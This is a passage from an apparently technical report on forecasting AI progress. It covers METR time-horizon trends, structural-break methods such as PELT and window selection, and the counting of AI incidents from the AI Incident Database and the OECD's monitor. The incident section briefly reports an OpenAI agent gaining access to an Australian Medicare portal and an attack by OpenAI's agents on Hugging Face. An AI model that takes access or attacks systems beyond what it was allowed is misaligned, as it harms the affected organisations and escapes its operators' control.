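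| Intermediate measure | RMSE from computing power (percentage points) | RMSE from release date (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date did best when combined with a measure of ability. But it was the worst direct predictor of scores across all 38 AI models, with an RMSE of 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for PC-1 and 8.0 for Elo. This is probably because companies keep releasing small, weak AI models alongside their best ones, so the date is a useful guide only to the best models.

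The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 points is too small to mean much with so few top AI models. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their forecasts because more of the leading AI models had an Elo rating. None of the six methods is a persistence forecast, which assumes that scores stay where they are, so the test does not show how much any of them improves on that assumption. Some test windows were only two months long, while the forecasts extended a year or more ahead.

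The paper's forecasts for January 2026 depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of an AI model. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The best public set-up solved 62.2% with the same model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore forecast 54% for their own simple tools and 87% for the best set-ups. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 55% and 66% respectively.

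Anthropic reported about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the forecast for the best set-ups. That forecast was made about a year ahead, but its error was no larger than those in the two-month tests. The result does not test the 54% forecast, which applies only to the simple tools.

Flaws in the benchmark make even this comparison uncertain. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog cited OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests and that AI models had seen solutions in training. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of those reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an AI system that had never seen the answers might stop improving near 84%. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%. A lower ceiling would have made their curve flatten earlier,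 while exposure to the solutions raises measured scores.

Their other forecasts are hard to prove wrong. They expected AI systems to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is reasonable given only eight data points, but nearly any outcome would be consistent with it.

### Forecasts published in advance

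A forecast published before the outcome is a better test than any reconstruction because nobody can adjust the candidates to fit the outcome. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also reported that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, but it compared the curves on the same data used to fit them. The AI models released since then provide new data for testing the trend.

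The forecasts in the table below start from the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and double it every seven months. The model's estimated horizon was 56 minutes on METR's original tasks and 60 minutes on the revised ones. METR published the measurements for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets of tasks in January 2026, and the two latest measurements come from Metavert's copy of the data file. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

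| AI model | Forecast, original tasks | Measured, original tasks | Forecast, revised tasks | Measured, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 101 min | 138 min (68–281) | 109 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 137 min | 289 min (110–1,268) | 146 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | | | 3.3 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | | | 4.0 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |

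The seven-month trend's forecasts were too low every time. The first two are still inside the measurement intervals on the original tasks, but just below them on the revised tasks. Whether the trend passed a test at the end of 2025 would therefore have depended on which set of tasks the forecaster used. The 2026 results are clearer evidence that the trend was too slow. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the trend forecasts only about 7 hours for Mythos Preview.

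METR's longer forecast may still come true. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives it as a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. Metavert reports a doubling time of 129 days on METR's current fit for AI models since 2023. If task length keeps doubling at that rate from 17.4 hours, it would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. The forecast's wide range could then contain the outcome even though its central growth rate was wrong.

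*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers one of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

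Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the rest of the year requires doubling about every seven months, so the median expert in effect continued METR's old trend. Doubling every 129 days would have given almost 6 hours. Most of the expected increase appeared in the new measurement less than three weeks later, but its interval runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, so it is not enough on its own to show that the panel's medians were too low. In April, bettors on Manifold had given an 86% chance that the horizon at 80% success would reach at least three hours during 2026, and the May estimate narrowly met that threshold.

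The panel made a clearer error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute considers this a substantial underestimate and notes that experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so the forecast of the score was wrong, but it is uncertain how far the model's true success rate was from the forecast.

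A METR staff member who knew the measurements well made the same kind of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, revisits that person's forecast from 14 January 2026. The author had started from a long-run doubling time that implied a 50% time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A month later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, the author expected more than 100 hours. Bettors in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* were more cautious that February, giving a 34% chance to more than 24 hours and 14% to more than 40.

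The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one work week. If so, the outcome is near 40 hours, which is at the edge of the January forecast and well short of the February revision. The revision may therefore have overcorrected for one surprising result. The comparison is inexact because METR had added much longer tasks by then.

These forecasts were mostly too low, but the evidence does not justify raising every forecast of AI progress. The errors concern tasks that a computer can check, and they are not independent, because several come from the same few AI models. Naam finds the opposite error in OpenAI's internal research work, where the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff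 found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A forecaster should therefore grade a method on the kind of work it will forecast.

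## Changes of regime and the choice of window

METR's seven-month doubling time described the years from 2019 to early 2025 well, but its forecasts were too low for every later AI model checked in the previous section. Progress had sped up, and the older readings lowered the forecasts. A regime is a stretch of time in which one process generates the data, and a structural break separates two regimes. The window is the part of the series that the forecaster uses to fit a candidate model.

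### How old readings help and harm

Old readings reduce random error because the forecaster then estimates the parameters from more data. If a break has occurred since, they also bias the forecast towards a process that has ended. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, split the expected squared error of a forecast accordingly:

expected squared error = σ²(1 + B + E)

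Here σ² is the variance of the noise after the break, and the 1 accounts for noise in the future reading. B is the squared bias from readings before the break, and E is the error from estimating the parameters with limited data. Starting the window earlier raises B but lowers E as long as the older readings are no noisier than the newer ones.

In the simplest case, a series fluctuates around a constant level that shifts once, and the noise stays the same. Then

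B + E = λ²δ² + (1 − λ) / v

where λ is the share of the window that lies before the break, δ is the shift divided by σ, and v is the number of readings since the break. The sum is smallest at

λ* = 1 / (2vδ²)

The forecaster should therefore use more old data when the break is small or recent. With four readings since a shift of half a standard deviation, λ* is one half, and the best window includes four old readings. It includes at most one if the shift is one standard deviation, and none if the shift is two. If λ* exceeds 1, the forecaster should use the whole series. For regressions with several predictors, Pesaran and Timmermann replace δ² with R = (δ′x)² / (x′Σ⁻¹x), where x holds the predictors' current values and Σ their average squares and products. R measures how much the break changes this particular forecast.

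The formula for λ* does not apply to a trend line, because it assumes that the predictors vary in the same way before and after the break, whereas dates only increase. But the trade-off remains. Suppose a record-setting AI model comes out every three months. Time horizons double every seven months up to the seventh model and every four months after it. Each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, about the same as METR's error for Claude Opus 4.5. After the eleventh model, a forecaster fits a line to the log horizons and forecasts one year ahead.

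| Readings from before the change | Bias (doublings) | Random error (doublings) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | a factor of 2.0 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.80 | a factor of 1.8 |
| 2 | −0.51 | 0.69 | a factor of 1.8 |
| 6 | −1.23 | 0.45 | a factor of 2.5 |

Including one or two readings from before the pace changed improves the forecast slightly, but including all six makes it much worse. This assumes the forecaster knows when the change happened, which is rarely true in practice.

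### METR's trend from three start dates

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three windows. The last column of the table shows how long a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would become after one year of growth at each doubling time.

| AI models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | not given | 43 hours |
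| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | not given | 209 hours |

The choice of start date changes the forecast by a factor of almost five. The interval for the trend since 2023 gives a range of 58 to 128 hours, a factor of about two, so a forecaster who reports only that interval leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

The shortest window is also the most sensitive to the choice of tasks. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give a forecast of 123 hours instead of 209. The longest window, which starts in 2019, combines results from two sets of tasks because METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new tasks.

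All three slopes are somewhat too steep because they predate the correction METR made on 3 March 2026. A line from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a rough idea of the effect. If the correction lowered only the later horizon, and by the full 20%, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93 days, and the one-year forecast would be about 180 hours.

The start dates are calendar years, not estimates of when a break occurred. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR had already noted in its original report that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it based this on only six data points. Results for the AI models of 2025 then supported the faster pace. These results are better evidence than a good fit to the six points, because METR had suggested the change before they existed.

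### Finding a break in the data

Segmented regression adds a bend to the trend line:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. The forecaster fits the equation by least squares for each possible τ and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The forecaster then uses BIC to compare this fit with a straight line, as Epoch AI did for its piecewise line.

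The previous section's ten quarterly readings came from an index that sped up after the fifth reading. The best-fitting bend falls between the fifth and sixth readings. Adding it to the straight line lowers the sum of squared residuals from 27.6 to 3.4 and improves BIC by 16 points. The estimated slopes are 2.3 and 4.5 points a quarter, almost exactly the true ones. The bent line's forecast for two years after the last reading is 167, much closer to the true value of 167.5 than the forecasts from the straight line and the quadratic.

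That series is unusually precise. In the example with eleven AI models, the pace rises by 0.32 doublings per release, and the standard error of the estimated change is 0.20 even if the forecaster knows when the change happened. A test at the usual 5% level would miss this break more often than not, even though the doubling time fell from seven months to four.

A series may also have several breaks. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced the PELT (pruned exact linear time) algorithm, which chooses the number and dates of the breaks together. It minimises the total misfit of the segments plus a penalty β for each break. A segment's misfit C can be −2 ln L, where L is its maximised likelihood, or, for segments with a constant level, the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean.

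PELT works through the series from left to right. For each date s, it computes the lowest possible total F(s) for the data up to s by trying every earlier date t as the last break:

F(s) = min over t of [F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) + β], starting from F(0) = −β

For these measures of misfit, the algorithm drops t as soon as F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) is at least F(s), because from then on a last break at s will always do at least as well as one at t. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) notes that the algorithm can discard such a date permanently. This pruning saves time without changing the answer.

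Speed hardly matters for a short series, because one hundred monthly counts have only 5,050 possible segments, which a computer can evaluate immediately without pruning. PELT's exact search is more useful. Killick and colleagues found that PELT located breaks substantially more accurately than binary segmentation, a common shortcut that splits the series at the best single break and then repeats the search within each part.

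The penalty determines how many breaks the forecaster finds. The ten quarterly readings give nine gains of 3, 1, 4, 1, 4, 5, 3, 6 and 4 points. Treated as one segment, the gains have a sum of squared deviations of 22.2, and a break after the fourth gain lowers it to 12.0. PELT finds only this break with any penalty between about 2.4 and 10.3, and none with a higher penalty. With a penalty just below 2.4, it finds three breaks, and two of the resulting segments are a single quarter long. A minimum segment length of two quarters would rule out these single-quarter segments.

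AIC and BIC correspond to penalties of 2p and p ln n per break on the −2 ln L scale, where p is the number of parameters that each break adds. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that runs it over a range of penalties. A break that appears across a wide range of penalties deserves more trust than one that appears only at a particular setting.

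A hidden Markov model treats regimes as states that can return. Each state has its own level or growth rate, and the series switches between states with fixed probabilities. The forecaster never observes the state, but updates the probability of each state with every new reading. Suppose the quarterly gain averages 2.25 points in a slow state and 4.5 in a fast one, with noise of 1.5 points, and the chance of switching is 10% a quarter. A forecaster who was 90% sure of the slow state last quarter starts this quarter with an 18% chance of the fast one. A gain of 5 points this quarter raises that chance to 53%.

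A hidden Markov model averages its forecast over both states and, unlike the other two methods, allows for future switches. But the forecaster must estimate the switching probabilities from past switches, and a series that has sped up once and never slowed down contains only one switch, with none in the other direction. Hidden Markov models therefore suit series that move back and forth better than a one-way change in AI progress, and they cannot predict a regime unlike any in the data.

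All three methods need enough readings on each side of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a window of at least two or three times the number of parameters, which means four to six readings for a straight line. In their tests they required ten readings between breaks. METR's 14 AI models are too few to put ten on each side, and with six on each side a break could fall in only three places.

None of these methods can therefore detect a change within the last few releases. In Lee's example from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the horizon of the previous leader, released two months earlier. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

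### Breaks with a known cause

A forecaster can also take the date of a break from an event, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Much weaker evidence of a break is then enough, because the forecaster has not searched for the most favourable date. If the level of a long series has not changed, allowing a break at a date fixed in advance still lowers −2 ln L by more than 3.8 in one case out of twenty. If the forecaster picks the best date from the middle 70% of the series, the threshold for the same one-in-twenty chance is about 9. BIC's penalty for two extra parameters in a series of 30 is only 6.8, so a search guided by BIC will sometimes find breaks that are not there.

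Splitting a series by a known cause can also separate AI models that a split by date would group together. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models lists the best non-reasoning models separately. Their scores rose from 128.8 points for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. At least five of them came out after the first reasoning model in September 2024. A break at that date would put these five in the new regime, while a split by type keeps them on the old trend. The split by type forecast well in Epoch AI's tests, though with the benefit of hindsight.

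Testing for a break at a fixed date loses much of its advantage if the forecaster chooses the cause after seeing the data. AI companies announce something important every few months, so a forecaster who sees a bend in a chart can nearly always find an event near it. If someone tests ten unrelated events at the 5% level on a series without a break, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 40%. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down the cause and its expected effect before looking at the later data, or by applying the stricter threshold for a break at an unknown date.

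The proposed cause also affects how long the forecaster should expect the new regime to last. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth since 2024 to rising spending on reinforcement learning. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending became a sizeable part of total computing costs. METR's later study of Anthropic found a further acceleration and, according to Infobae, attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in development, with great uncertainty. Growth from that source could speed up again as AI systems improve. A forecaster who extends the latest slope unchanged is in effect assuming that growth will neither slow, as the first account predicts, nor speed up, as the second allows.

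The study also shows that an estimate of acceleration depends on the baseline window. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were a third higher than this baseline, the estimate would fall from 2 to 1.5 times.

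### Methods that adapt without a break date

Several methods reduce the influence of old data without any estimate of when a break occurred:

- Differencing, in its simplest version, adds the average past change to the last value, so a past jump in level no longer matters. A faster-adapting version repeats only the latest change.
- Intercept correction keeps the fitted model but shifts its forecasts by the latest residual.
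- Discounting gives each reading a fixed fraction of the weight of the next one.
- Averaging over windows means fitting the same model from several start dates and taking the mean of the forecasts.

The table shows their forecasts from the ten quarterly readings for two years after the last reading, when the true value is 167.5. The last column gives the random error as a multiple of the error in one reading.

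| Method | Forecast | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all ten readings | 156 | 1.4 |
| The same line with intercept correction | 158 | 1.6 |
| Last value plus the average change | 159 | 2.1 |
| Line with discounting (factor 0.7) | 162 | 1.9 |
| Average of lines from the first six start dates | 162 | 1.8 |
| Last value plus the latest change, repeated | 163 | 12 |
| Line with one estimated bend | 167 | at least 2.6 |
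| Straight line through the last five readings | 167 | 3.2 |

Discounting and averaging remove about half of the bias but modestly increase random error. Repeating the latest change did well here by luck, since with a random error of 12 it could as easily have been far off. Intercept correction helps most at short lead times. It reduces the line's error from 3.7 points to 1.6 one quarter ahead, but only from 11 to 9 two years ahead, because it doesn't change the slope.

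Pesaran and Timmermann compared several such methods on simulated economic series. Each series depended on its own recent values and those of one other variable, and the forecasts were one step ahead. The table shows results for 100 observations with a break after the 75th, averaged over 5,000 simulations. Each figure is a method's mean squared error divided by the error from using all the data, so values below 1 are an improvement.

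| What changed | Only data after the estimated break | Average over windows, no break date | Best past window, no break date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| The other variable's effect, from 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| The other variable's effect, from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only the noise, which quadrupled | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The last column uses the window that best forecast the latest quarter of the data. For the large break, estimating its date and discarding all earlier data worked best. For the small break, averaging over windows did better because the date was hard to estimate. When only the noise had changed, looking for a break made forecasts noticeably worse because it led the forecaster to discard good data.

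Their optimal share of old data, λ*, was less useful in practice than in theory because estimating it requires the date and size of the break. Errors in both estimates generally made the forecasts slightly worse than starting at the estimated break. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) proposed an alternative to this window that gave smaller errors in simulations. For models that predict a series from its own past, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* found that the best window also depends on whether the break makes the series more or less persistent.

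These simulations had 25 observations after the break, and none of the series had a rising trend like AI capabilities do. A forecaster of AI progress may have only five observations after a suspected break, which makes dating it even harder. Averaging over start dates is therefore a sensible default, unless the break is large compared with the measurement error or the forecaster named its cause in advance. The average will still lag behind a real acceleration, so a forecast several years ahead should also show the result for each start date.

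## Turning incident reports into a count series

Incident counts depend on how people and software collect reports as well as on the harm itself. The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries from May to July 2026, 36% more than in the previous three months, partly because one editor decided to go back through local news from Kosovo. A forecaster testing the series for structural breaks might mistake this rise for a lasting change in harm.

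### How two databases collect events

Human editors run the AI Incident Database and group all reports of one event under a single ID. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors record public allegations and do not rule on every claim. In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

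*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. The February, May and August 2026 editions list 108, 109 and 148, which brings the IDs up to 1618. Of the 148 in the August edition, at least 15 concern Kosovo and one is a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harms occur.

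A series that counts incidents by the date they were entered therefore tracks the editors' work. Counting them by the date they happened is better, but earlier totals then keep changing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, but Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database is still updating its counts for past years.

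The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the much larger, automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. In mid-September 2026, *AIM* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. The methodology page gives the number of new entries a day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The lower figure fits better with Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which reports 435 for one month at the start of 2026 and a recent monthly average above 300.

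These entries give only a rough count of harms. Of the 16 newest in mid-September, eight were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job cuts. Two seem to cover the same disclosure by Anthropic, while another combines the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. That entry is dated 4 September, although the attack took place in July. AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD says that later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can count more than once. The OECD replaced its older classifiers with language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling earlier entries. Until it finishes, a jump in the count at that date may come from the change of method.

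### Three causes of the same rise

The expected number of reported incidents in a month is a product of three factors:

expected count = E × r × p

E is exposure, the amount of use over which incidents can occur. The rate r is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and p is the probability that a harmful event gets into the database. In this invented example, doubling E, r or p doubles the count.

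| | Uses per month | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Actual harms | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 million | 2 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| More use | 200 million | 2 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| More dangerous use | 100 million | 4 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| More reporting | 100 million | 2 | 10% | 200 | 20 |

The forecast depends on why the count is rising. Use can keep growing for years, but the share of incidents reported cannot pass 100%, so better reporting can raise the count at most twentyfold, starting from a 5% share. The database's count rose 55%, from 233 to 362 incidents. If the use of AI doubled in the same year, the number of reported incidents per unit of use (the product of r and p) fell by 22%.

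With data on exposure, the forecaster can fit a count model of the form

ln(expected count) = ln E + a + bt

The term ln E is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1, so b measures the growth of r × p. Separating r from p requires more evidence, such as a second source that records nearly every event.

For most AI harms, nobody publishes a measure of exposure like miles driven for car accidents. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfake tools from the stars (users' bookmarks) of eight software repositories on GitHub, halving the weight of old stars every 24 months. From February to September 2025, the database averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, about twice the average of 6.7 over the preceding two years. But the risk adjusted for exposure fell back almost to its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown. Either each tool had become less harmful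 or stars had grown faster than use, and we can't tell which from the data. Star counts also exclude people who use a commercial service instead of downloading code.

Abraham and colleagues included Google searches for "deepfake" in their model to allow for changes in p. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p-value = 0.121). Serious incidents also increase searches, so this adjustment can remove some of the real increase in harm.

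Another option is to forecast each type of harm as a share of all incidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks the relative coverage of 14 themes in the OECD's data. A general increase in media interest doesn't affect these shares if it raises coverage of every theme by the same proportion. But a theme's share can fall even as its incidents become more frequent.

### Incidents that have not yet arrived

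The latest months of an incident series are always incomplete. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. A count of government notifications made at the end of August would have missed this incident. Comparing that June count with a complete month from the year before would have biased the comparison towards a decline.

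Nowcasting corrects for this. The forecaster uses older incidents to estimate F(d), the share that arrive within d months of the event, and divides each recent count by the share that should have arrived by now:

estimated total = incidents so far / F(d)

If a month will eventually have N incidents and each arrives independently, the typical error of the estimate is √(N(1 − F)/F). The table shows an invented series in which every month eventually has 20 incidents.

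| Month | Arrived so far | Expected share | Estimated total | Typical error | Effect of one more arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 5 | 25% | 20 | 7.7 | +4 |
| One month earlier | 10 | 50% | 20 | 4.5 | +2 |
| Two months earlier | 16 | 80% | 20 | 2.2 | +1.25 |
| Three months earlier | 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 | not applicable |

Errors in F also matter most at the end of the series. If the true share for the latest month is 20% and we use 25%, the estimate will on average be 20% too low. The same five-point error at a true share of 80% lowers it by only 6%. Division cannot correct a month with no reports yet, since zero divided by any share is still zero. In a sparse series it is better to add ln F to the model as a second offset, so that a recent zero counts as only weak evidence of a low incident rate.

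Reporting delays are easy to underestimate. In October, the August incidents reported so far all have delays of about two months or less, because those with longer delays are still missing. Averaging all the delays seen so far will therefore make reporting appear to have become faster when it hasn't. The estimate of F should either use only events old enough for nearly all reports to have arrived or correct for the missing reports.

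For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median reporting delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, with 97.7% of incidents reported within four months. They corrected the counts for the last four months and limited the correction to a factor of five. Vehicle incidents had a mean delay of 170 days, although their fitted curve has a median of only 17 days. A few incidents reported years later raise the mean, and correcting only the last few months cannot account for them.

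These delays run from the event to the media report. The AI Incident Database's chart of reporting lag also stops at the first published report. But a forecaster who downloads the data also has to wait for an editor to enter the incident, which can take much longer, as the wrongful arrest from 2021 shows. Correcting only for the publication delay therefore leaves the latest counts too low. Saving a dated copy of the database every month solves this, because successive copies show how long each month's count keeps rising.

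### Media reports and mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars provide a rare check on media-based counts. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database has 75 such incidents over the whole series. In the period covered by both sources, it had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

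The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. Shifting the media series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it to 0.199, which is still not statistically significant. With such small counts, chance would keep the correlation low even if the media series were a fair sample of the collisions. For example, if there were ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and each had the same 6% chance of reaching the database, the expected correlation would be only about 0.37. Both measured correlations are lower than that, so random sampling explains only part of the mismatch.

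Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance would give 9.7%. Cohen's κ expresses this as the share of the possible improvement on chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scale of phases partly explains the result. Of the 85 months, 46 had no media-reported incident, and the state never had a month in that phase, so agreement could not have exceeded 46%. The figure of 85 months is doubtful, because the paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months.

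PELT, the break-finding algorithm, found three breaks in the media series and five in the collision series. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The two series differed most tellingly after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, when one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the media series rose slightly over the following six months because the affair attracted so much coverage, so a forecaster with only the media data would have got the direction of the change wrong.

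But the two sources do not cover the same events. The database also includes incidents outside California, crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a case in which a navigation app sent drivers towards wildfires. Reading the reports helped Abraham and colleagues identify the main changes in exposure. They set aside the Tesla cases, focused on California and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. But they already knew the history of the industry, so this is weak evidence that a panel of experts could spot such changes as they happen.

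We can use the mileage data to compare trends with and without adjusting for exposure. The p-value in the table is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no real trend.

| Vehicle series | Period | Change per month | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | July 2014 to February 2025 | +0.006 | 0.775 |
| Raw count | December 2020 to November 2024 | −0.007 | not given |
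| Incidents per million miles | December 2020 to November 2024 | −0.023 | 0.274 |

Abraham and colleagues take the falling rate per mile as a sign that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. Over four years, the slope would lower the rate by about 1.1 incidents per million miles, which is large relative to the average rate of 1.67. But with a p-value of 0.274, the data are also compatible with no change. The calculation divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone, so expansion into other states would raise the apparent rate. The trend line also gives every month equal weight, although the rate is much noisier in months with few miles. A count model with ln(miles) as its offset would handle the uneven mileage better.

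### What one unit of the count is

In the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, the variance equals the mean. Counts with a higher variance are called overdispersed, and how overdispersed the same vehicle data look depends on the unit. In one appendix, Abraham and colleagues state that the variance is 12 to 14 times the mean in both of their case studies. In another, monthly vehicle incidents have a variance of 0.75 and a mean of 0.62, a ratio of 1.2.

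The larger figure probably refers to media reports by date of publication, though the paper does not state this outright. It cannot refer to vehicle incidents by date of event. No month had more than four of these, and counts between 0 and 4 with a mean of 0.62 have a variance of at most 0.62 × (4 − 0.62) = 2.1, or 3.4 times the mean. The paper also mentions adding up reports by month when it describes its data processing, and the appendix with the ratio of 1.2 contrasts it with an earlier analysis by report date. There were 565 reports in 128 months, or 4.4 a month, so a variance 12 to 14 times the mean would be 53 to 62. This is close to the residual variance of 65 for a forecasting model elsewhere in the paper, which would be impossible for the incident counts.

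Reports are overdispersed because they come in clusters. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution and each produces K reports in the same month, the ratio for reports is

variance / mean = mean of K + (variance of K) / (mean of K)

The mean of K is 565/75, or about 7.5 reports per incident. The variance-to-mean ratio would be 7.5 even if every incident received equal coverage, and a standard deviation of 6.4 reports per incident would raise it to 13. Press coverage alone can therefore produce the overdispersion, even if the harms do not cluster.

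A Poisson model is adequate for incidents counted by date of event. The negative binomial distribution, which allows extra variance, improved the log-likelihood by only 0.1. Poisson intervals for reports would be too narrow by a factor of about 3.6, the square root of 13.

The unit even affects the direction of the trend. Counted by date of event, vehicle incidents rose by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007), but the paper mentions a declining trend when they are counted by report date. The 44% rise is about 0.006 incidents a month, the same slope as in the table above, where the p-value is 0.775. The two p-values cannot both belong to the same series. With a variance of 0.75 over 128 months, a slope of 0.006 has a p-value below 0.01. A p-value of 0.775 requires a variance about a hundred times as large, close to that of the media reports. The "flat" raw trend since 2014 therefore probably comes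 from a mix-up of units, and the incident count most likely rose.

A forecast of harm should use the number of incidents by the date they happened, with duplicate reports merged. Report counts suit forecasts of media attention or of the workload of the people who process the reports.

### Reporting laws as breaks with known dates

When a law makes reporting compulsory, the probability that an incident is reported, p, can jump from one month to the next while the harm stays the same. In California, companies reported around ten collisions a month, more than ten times the number of vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, although many of the collisions were too minor to make the news. The dates of such jumps are public in advance, but they can change.

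| Law | What developers must report | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

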